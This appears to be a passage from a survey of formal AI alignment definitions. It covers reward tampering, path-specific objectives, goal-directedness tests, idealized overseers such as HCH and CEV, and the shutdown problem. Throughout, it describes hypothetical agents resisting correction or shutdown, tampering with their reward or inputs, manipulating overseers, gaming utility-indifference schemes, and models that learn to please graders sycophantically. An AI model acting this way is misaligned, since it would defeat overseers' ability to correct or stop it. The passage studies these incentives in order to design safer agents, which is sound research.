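The diagram can't show which changes to Θ count as tampering, since a user who corrects a mistake in the reward function also changes Θ. Designers have to say which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions they expect it to match what they intend. Tampering means influencing the reward function by breaking those conditions.

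Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its task is to collect diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

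One solution is *current-reward-function optimization*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, a standard agent tries to maximize the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t. The modified agent instead maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), evaluating every future state with the reward function it has at time k. It gains nothing directly from changing the function to give higher rewards, because the change doesn't raise the score of any given future.

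The cost is *time-inconsistency*. An agent might spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then have its reward function corrected and spend several more moving them out. Designers can deal with this in two ways:

- If the agent takes later changes of objective into account, it has a new reason to interfere. It can protect its present goal by preventing corrections. In the grid world, it avoids the user and collects rocks.
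- If the agent plans as though its present function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to prevent or seek a correction. In the grid world, it passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds.

The second agent does what its designers want, but partly because the user is on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent's objective would give it no reason to go there and find out that it was collecting the wrong thing. The first agent would better protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether this protection matters more than letting users make changes. Carey's thesis also uses these diagrams to define conditions for safe shutdown.

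Both designs depend on assumptions that are easy to miss without a diagram. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Another approach makes the intended reward function something the agent must learn about but cannot change. In the grid world, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy. The agent's remaining incentive is to get better information, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

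Input tampering needs its own solution. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera knows that they are pictures, so it should earn nothing for them. But this only works if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. That is now the hard part, and it is very close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the diagram does not solve.

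### Path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender and the current-reward-function agent both ignore one route to utility and keep the others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. People's political beliefs are an example. Designers may not know which beliefs a recommender should encourage, or may think it would be wrong to encourage any.

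A *path-specific objective* scores an action a by the expected utility U it would produce if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under a default action a₀. The agent maximizes this score. Because its action cannot affect the score through Z, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. A path-specific agent scores its options as though the person will stay where they are. Under that assumption the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

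The agent still reacts to what happens. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes advantage of the result. They consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes without trying to cause them. It also means the objective offers no protection against accidents.

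Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not under random fumbling.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. The designers of a real recommender would have to show that their users' opinions are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues say seems hard to prove. The content that most interests a user might also happen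 to radicalize them, in which case the recommender would radicalize them as a side effect, with no incentive to do so.

### Limits of the diagrams

Every conclusion depends on the diagram being correct. If designers leave out an arrow, the test can miss an incentive that the system has. *Agent Incentives* argues that the arrows often follow from choices the designers made, such as what the reward depends on. This is convincing for the predicted clicks in the recommender, but less so for how posts affect a person's opinions.

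Carey discusses another possible source, the causal knowledge inside the AI. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent which achieves its goals across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey points out that real systems aren't fully general, so they don't always have such a model. Their causal knowledge may also be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

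A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The functions behind the arrows could make the effect zero or negligible. The incentive's strength is hard to measure because the definition refers to a situation that can't occur, in which a user sees one post but has the opinions another would have produced. Carey suggests adding assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test. In the thesis, Carey counts only a handful of later works that used these concepts in practical experiments.

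Even a finding of "no incentive" can be misleading if several parts of a system learn together. In an *actor-critic* system, one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the actor's action doesn't affect that score through the state of the world, so the test finds no incentive to control the world. But the critic learns to predict real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world. Everitt and colleagues say the single-decision test applies if nothing else in the system adapts to the hypothetical change.

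The definitions also concern optimal policies, and no real system is optimal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* replies that incentives matter most for systems capable enough to act on them, so a design without an incentive to tamper should remain safe from tampering as capability grows. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the formalism to agents that make repeated decisions with limited cognitive resources. Their models can include how an agent forms memories and the resources this takes, and smaller models can be combined into larger ones. This relaxes the assumption of perfect reasoning, but the agent still does as well as it can within its limits, and so far the framework covers only one agent at a time.

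### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022, in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training strengthens whatever in a network led to reward. The network may develop habits and perhaps goals as a result, but getting reward is not necessarily one of those goals.

For example, suppose engineers reward a robot for putting litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever made it notice litter and carry it there. The robot might later understand that it could seize the computer that calculates its reward and set the reward as high as it liked. On Turner's view, it need not want to, because it never did this in training and so was never rewarded for it. The diagram would still contain a path from the robot's actions through the reward function, but that path would not be a reason for anything the robot does.

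One answer is that the theorems don't address what a trained network ends up pursuing, which is a question of inner alignment. Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal, and say that their paper addresses only outer alignment. This answer defends the mathematics, but anyone applying the theorems to a given system must still show that it is the kind of agent they describe.

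The AI in the camera scheme clearly optimizes predicted ratings, because it searches for plans that score high on them. For systems without such a search, we have to look at training. If an agent happens to find a way to tamper and gets more reward as a result, the training algorithm will reinforce the tampering, whether or not the network has any concept of reward. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found experimentally that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader.

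Turner's argument seems right as a warning against inferring a system's goals from its causal diagram. An incentive to tamper can still cause harm, though, because either planning or training could discover ways to act on it. And if a network has learned some other goal, it may have its own reasons to interfere with its reward, such as preventing engineers from training that goal away. Removing the incentive from the training objective would not remove those reasons.

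### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far language models pursue goals at all. A model that often fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be making full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the formula

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the model's abilities − random performance).

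A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17. If its towers average 16.5, it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over chance, so its score is 0.75.

To estimate the best performance a model could achieve, the researchers test each skill separately and simulate a model that uses all of them fully. In one task, the model could measure blocks any number of times, but each reading was noisy. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Most of the models,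 all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models.

This definition covers only the goal in the prompt, but the goals that matter for tampering are the model's intrinsic ones. A model could score low because it is pursuing something else, such as the short answers its training may have favoured. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would also be valuable to measure directedness towards intrinsic goals.

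Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have learned from its training data that keys are usually worth having, though the experiment can't show this.

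Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks called probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps to distinguish a model that represents the goal in the wrong place from one that isn't heading for it. They cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from behaviour alone, particularly when the agent's picture of the world is wrong or its situation changes. Researchers can check the probes against an exact map of the grid, but nobody has an equivalent for any goals a language model might have outside it.

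## Alignment defined by what a trusted or idealized overseer would approve

In a causal influence diagram, the agent's utility is given, so somebody still has to decide what it should be. One can choose a judge and define good behaviour as whatever the judge would approve, instead of listing everything people value.

Philosophers have long used this kind of definition. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

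In AI alignment, the general approach goes by the name *indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a website of explanations about mathematics and AI, puts the idea in one line. The utility of a possible world w is

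U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

This definition identifies an overseer without specifying what they would approve. Proposals differ mainly in what the overseer evaluates and how idealized the overseer is.

### Approving actions one at a time

The simplest version uses a real person as the overseer. In 2014 Christiano proposed *approval-directed* agents. Before each step, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't need a goal for how the world should end up, which may make mistakes less dangerous. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, whereas an approval-directed agent whose apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly will probably just do a careless job.

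The overseer has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing if it drives across, and believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it does so little harm, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and the agent takes it.

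The agent's decisions can't be better than the overseer's judgement. In chess, it would play moves that look good to the overseer, even if stronger ones exist. An agent that searches through long plans might also find one whose description manipulates the overseer into approving it. Having the overseer rate single actions makes this less likely, but the overseer still needs to be at least as capable as the process that proposes them. Christiano therefore wanted to strengthen the overseer and the agent together, in small steps.

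### A person who consults copies of themselves

In 2016 Christiano precisely defined a much stronger overseer, which he called *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question Hugh asks it exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on.

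HCH can be defined in levels. H₀ is Hugh working alone, and Hₙ is Hugh with the ability to ask Hₙ₋₁ questions. HCH is the limit as n grows. A comment under Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* gives a similar construction in which a prediction algorithm replaces the copies. Each level needs its own training process, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many training steps, and real systems can only approximate it.

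Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a medical study supports its conclusion. He asks three copies of himself one question each, each copy does the same with three more copies, and this continues for ten levels. The bottom level has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies, each of whom might check one calculation. The imaginary process M in the debate safety case is similar.

HCH replaces "what Hugh would think after long reflection" with a definite procedure, but the two might give different answers. Some kinds of understanding take one person months of continuous study. If each copy of Hugh works for only an hour, it's unclear whether any number of copies could understand a poem in a language that Hugh would need a year to learn. A mistake by a copy near the bottom of the hierarchy can also mislead every copy above it.

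### Coherent extrapolated volition

Other proposals use a more idealized judge. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a judge's verdict precisely enough to serve as an AI's goal. He didn't consider the result an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal to meet his "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

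*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an older proposal of this kind, and the best known. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the relevant facts.

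*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". It acts on these wishes only where they agree.

The most ambitious part of Yudkowsky's definition is the one about becoming the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but tells himself he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

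Yudkowsky names three things that can make a volition hard to act on:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would accept the point about the boxes at once, but he might find the wishes of a far wiser Fred incomprehensible.

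Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

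### Delegating to a slightly later self

CEV extrapolates a long way from people as they are. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting there by many short steps, in an appendix to the report on eliciting latent knowledge. This is the delegation scheme behind their hope that narrow answers are enough, and they don't present it as fully precise. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. In one it locks the door tonight, and in another it doesn't. Each future contains a version of its owner tomorrow.
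2. The owner asks plain questions about these versions, such as whether they are safe and have eaten, and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions.
3. The AI predicts whom that version would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

The owner never has to judge the far future, because later people who have had time to learn will do that. The owner can also pick someone other than their future self, for instance if they are about to die.

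Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. An AI may also be unable to predict what people will think in the distant future, but they argue that it hardly needs to. It has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide what to do with these. An AI that can compete with power-seeking rivals should at least be able to work out that future people would be unhappy to find they had lost all their power. But the scheme assumes that an AI can compete for influence and still keep people safe and fairly happy without too much difficulty.

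### Keeping the judge out of the future being judged

An AI that optimizes for future people's approval could try to make them easier to please. Suppose it can spend a year either earning money for its owner or persuading the owner to be content with very little. The owner would rate the result 7 out of 10 after a year of earning and 10 out of 10 after a year of persuasion. If the AI is judged by the rating the owner would give afterward, it does better by persuading.

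Christiano and colleagues therefore want one person to evaluate both futures from outside, by asking the AI what would happen in each. This person might give 7 to the year of earning and 2 to the year of persuasion. The AI now gains nothing by lowering its owner's standards, because the outside judge's standards determine the score. In a causal diagram, no path leads from the AI's action through the judge's standards to the AI's utility. The idea is a special case of *decoupled* reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018. The drawback is that the judge may have different preferences from the people whose lives they are judging.

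The separation protects the judge only from the plan under evaluation, not from earlier manipulation that neither the judge nor anyone else in the chain can recognize. The paperclip advertisement from the ELK report is an example, because earlier people in the chain would have no reason to skip the person who saw it.

The remedy is to compare the advertisement with other harmless-looking ones. This amounts to taking an average, in which 999 ordinary viewers might outweigh one who loves paperclips. It works because such manipulation is rare unless somebody carefully selects for it. But it requires the AI to report what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after someone solves ELK.

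Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 possible mixtures of air slowly drive people mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. Only the people who breathe ordinary air stay sane, so the average reflects the judgment of the mad. The proportions are the same as in the advertisement example, but here the exception is right. Christiano and colleagues would therefore presume that the average is right unless there are good arguments against it. One such argument is that ordinary air is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They don't want to trust whatever would happen by default, because that might include an adversary's manipulation.

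This seems reasonable, but it means that someone has to judge which conditions are good for thinking. The numbers alone can't settle that.

### Whether "idealized" already contains the answer

Every definition of an idealized judge risks relying on value judgments of its own. If Firth's "impartial" means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, the definition already assumes a particular ethical view. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, concedes that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden".

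In the case of Fred and Steve, Yudkowsky imagines weakening Fred's hatred and asking what he would then want. One could just as well weaken Fred's scruples, but Yudkowsky chooses the hatred because Fred himself hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Someone who valued hatred would be extrapolated differently, so the method depends on what people are like to begin with. CEV is also supposed to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, but some version of each person has to express that wish first.

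Different idealizations of the same person can disagree. Suppose Fred comes from a remote community that has never heard of AI, and has to spend years learning enough to design one. Yudkowsky accepts that Fred would probably arrive at different designs depending on the course his life took. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes more generally that people can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of their various hypothetical selves, but that "what my idealized self would want" can't play the role that objective moral truths play for people who believe in them. In his view, people have to decide who to become, so they can't just try to approximate whoever they would become.

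One reply from defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that the AI only needs people to agree on some things. Nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips after learning more, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect them from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings. Arbital says that if an extrapolation method finds no agreement even about paperclips, its designers have probably chosen a silly method.

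Another reply is that people can agree on a method before they agree on the answer. For example, two physicists might disagree about whether the mass of an electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams or 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would want an AI with the other's figure built in, or a compromise between the two, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Defenders also point out that the alternative is to build in today's values, which could be as mistaken as those of ancient Greeks, who might have told their AI to maximize glorious deaths in battle.

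The reply about agreement seems the strongest because it turns CEV into a partial definition. People can then definitely reject some versions of CEV without knowing which version is right.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses a flaw in one way to combine people's conflicting wishes under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Everyone's representatives bargain, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Suppose 99 percent of people would use that power to create a heaven worth +1 to everybody else, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. For the 99 percent, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The spiteful 1 percent could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out the random dictator.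 He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Finding flaws this way may not reveal all of them. Arbital warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

### Whether anyone can compute or check the verdict

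Nobody can run HCH or calculate humanity's extrapolated volition. Defenders of these definitions can reply that an estimate is often good enough. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you can guess they would want the lemonade.

However, the friend can tell you if you guessed wrong. Yudkowsky says that people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere. He thinks AI calls for different precautions. But nobody could confirm an AI's prediction of what a much wiser humanity would want. An AI that learned from cases people can check might have learned to predict what people think instead, like the human simulator in the ELK problem.

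Inspecting the results before acting on them would help, but a programmer who can reject the results could impose their own wishes on everyone else, which CEV is partly meant to prevent. For these and other reasons, Arbital describes CEV as far too hard a target for the first advanced AI and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

### Experts as a stand-in for the ideal judge

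Since researchers have no idealized overseer to compare a method with, they can use experts instead. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind, now known as *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model to get the best results they can without help from experts, who then check the results. If non-experts get 50 percent of answers right alone and 80 percent with the model, and experts get 90 percent, the method has closed three quarters of the gap between non-experts and experts.

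Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in 2022, using existing answer keys in place of live experts. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about long texts that they had little time to read. People using the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

Such experiments make the quality of oversight measurable, which HCH and CEV do not. But they need tasks at which experts still outperform the model, and these become rarer as models improve. Success also doesn't show that the method would work with a model that was trying to mislead the people using it.

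### Training for a better evaluator than the real one

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to get behaviour that would satisfy a better evaluator than any used in training. They note that a strong model can sometimes avoid copying a weak supervisor's errors, but it tends to learn systematic ones, such as favouring answers that agree with the user. They therefore include a description of the evaluator in each training prompt, and after training they replace it with a description of a better one. They hope the model already has some idea of what an ideal evaluator would want, and that the new description will lead it to act accordingly.

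In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on political responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four viewpoints, none of them neutral, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint. The researchers then tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of prompts labeled "unbiased", and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether it treated both sides alike. It was even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without labels and 49.4 percent for one trained with shuffled labels.

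The original model scored 82.0 percent with the same instruction and no extra training, though it refused more often. The labels therefore undid slightly less than half the damage from the biased data. Harris and colleagues caution that the grader is closely related to the model that wrote the training data, which may have inflated the gains.

In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. About half the answers were wrong. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving it, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage between 33 and 100. At test time, the researchers set the percentage in the prompt to 0.

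Without labels, the trained models had a false-positive rate (wrongly approving the user's answer) of 47.9 percent and an accuracy of 51.5 percent, about what a model would get by approving everything. With labels, the false-positive rate fell to 21.6 percent and accuracy rose to 73.8 percent. These figures are averages over nine models, six of which learned to follow the label and three of which stayed sycophantic.

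This is a smaller step towards an ideal evaluator than it may appear. When s was below 1 (labels below about 67 percent), rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than approving it. Half of the training range therefore rewarded honesty, and with the 0 percent label the model had to extend a pattern it had already seen.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the description of the evaluator may be inaccurate, but they think it is easier to describe one's feedback accurately than to give the right feedback. The second is that a model might conclude that the ideal evaluator doesn't exist and keep trying to please the real one. They expect models to take the description at least partly at face value, but they are uncertain and think the problem deserves more attention.

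Both experiments used tasks whose answers the researchers could already score. They could still write a description of an evaluator wiser than anyone available, but they would have no independent way to tell whether the model had done what that evaluator wanted.

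## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

If people can't be sure that an AI has correctly worked out what they want, they will want to be able to stop and correct it. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept this. It looks like an easier target than alignment, since people could still safely fix a corrigible system that had the wrong goals.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe four things a corrigible system does:

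- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Most goals give an agent reasons to resist being shut down or having its goal changed, because it will usually achieve more of what it wants if neither happens. Even if deception is penalized, the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has such a reason.

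### Reducing correction to a button

They didn't know how to formalize all of this, so they studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
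2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Under this narrower definition, the agent no longer has to accept changes to its goals or repair a broken shutdown button, and manipulation matters only if it affects whether someone presses the button.

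The simplest combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50 percent, and the agent can give up 1 to prevent it. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and interfering is worth 9, so the agent interferes. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent has an incentive to get people to press the button, and might do something harmful to make them. Only a shutdown utility of 10 removes both incentives, and the required value changes whenever the expected utility of normal operation does.

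### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested making an AI indifferent to whether its overseers destroy it. Soares and colleagues use a version of this idea that adjusts the payment automatically. If the agent's first action is a, its utility is U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) when somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

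The adjustment replaces the utility the agent expects from shutting down with the utility it would have expected without a button press. Its expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any utility just to change the probability of a press.

The problem comes from the words "no press". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

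| Action | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 (no press) | 0 (no press) | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 (no press) | 10 (press, with compensation) | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. E[U_N | no press] is therefore 10, and the agent gets the same amount as compensation when the coin lands tails. So the agent builds the arm, which breaks condition 3. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

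Utility indifference also fails condition 4. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would lower U_N by 1. If the machines don't obey, a shutdown will lower U_S by a million. The adjustment compensates the agent for the loss in U_S, so it avoids the loss in U_N by writing software that ignores shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, but that this problem would be harder to fix because compensation is central to the method.

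### Thornley's narrower problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks only that an agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley drops the condition about building other agents, and notes that corrigibility would also require the agent to let people modify it and to repair the button. The narrower problem allows more general theorems, which don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

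One theorem gives six conditions under which an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Another suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. For example, an agent might have a short run or a long one, discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are also *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, then it can consider each short run equal to at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one are then ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a preference that could lead it to interfere with the button. A third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to control the button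 later, and that the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

A safe agent therefore has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Thornley chose to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent that ends at shutdown. The agent can rank trajectories of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if one looks much better.

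Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and plain mint equally, they would always take mint with chips over pistachio.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. But resisting usually changes only how likely the agent is to run for each length of time, and it usually uses up resources. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, a POST-agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent will get 3 units of utility if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, and each is equally likely. By giving up 1 unit in either case, it can raise the chance of a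 late shutdown to 90 percent. An ordinary agent expects 6.5 if it does nothing and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 if it resists, so it resists. A POST-agent would get 2 instead of 3 after an early shutdown and 9 instead of 10 after a late one, so it doesn't resist. This holds even if the agent values something nobody else wants, such as paperclips.

The property is also simple enough to train for. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) lower an agent's reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. In small grid worlds, their agents learned to choose different lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

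### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, bring the person back into the definition. In their causal influence diagram, the agent first does something that may influence a person, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has built shut down. This includes requests that the person would never actually make.
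- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would do worse in expectation by letting it continue.
- *Caution*: the expected value of shutting down is never below zero for the person, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent doesn't harm the person on average. For example, suppose letting it continue would be worth 4 in half of cases and −10 in the other half, and shutting it down is worth 0. A vigilant person stops it in the bad cases, so the average is 2 instead of −3. The guarantee also requires caution, because an agent without it could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be worth −20, and even a vigilant person would then let it continue at −10.

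This definition restores the requirement about other agents that Thornley drops, and it refers to behaviour instead of intentions, which makes it easier to test. But it no longer rules out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the overall effect was good.

Shutdown instructability protects people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt compare it with *shutdown alignment*, in which the agent shuts down whenever it should but doesn't have to wait for a request. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user values. If the user came to value being obeyed, this chatbot would make things worse for them, but a shutdown-instructable one would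 not.

The definition is hard to use directly because vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the person. If engineers could calculate that, they could build an agent that maximizes it and has much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximating vigilance with methods like debate between AIs.

### Five utility terms in order of priority

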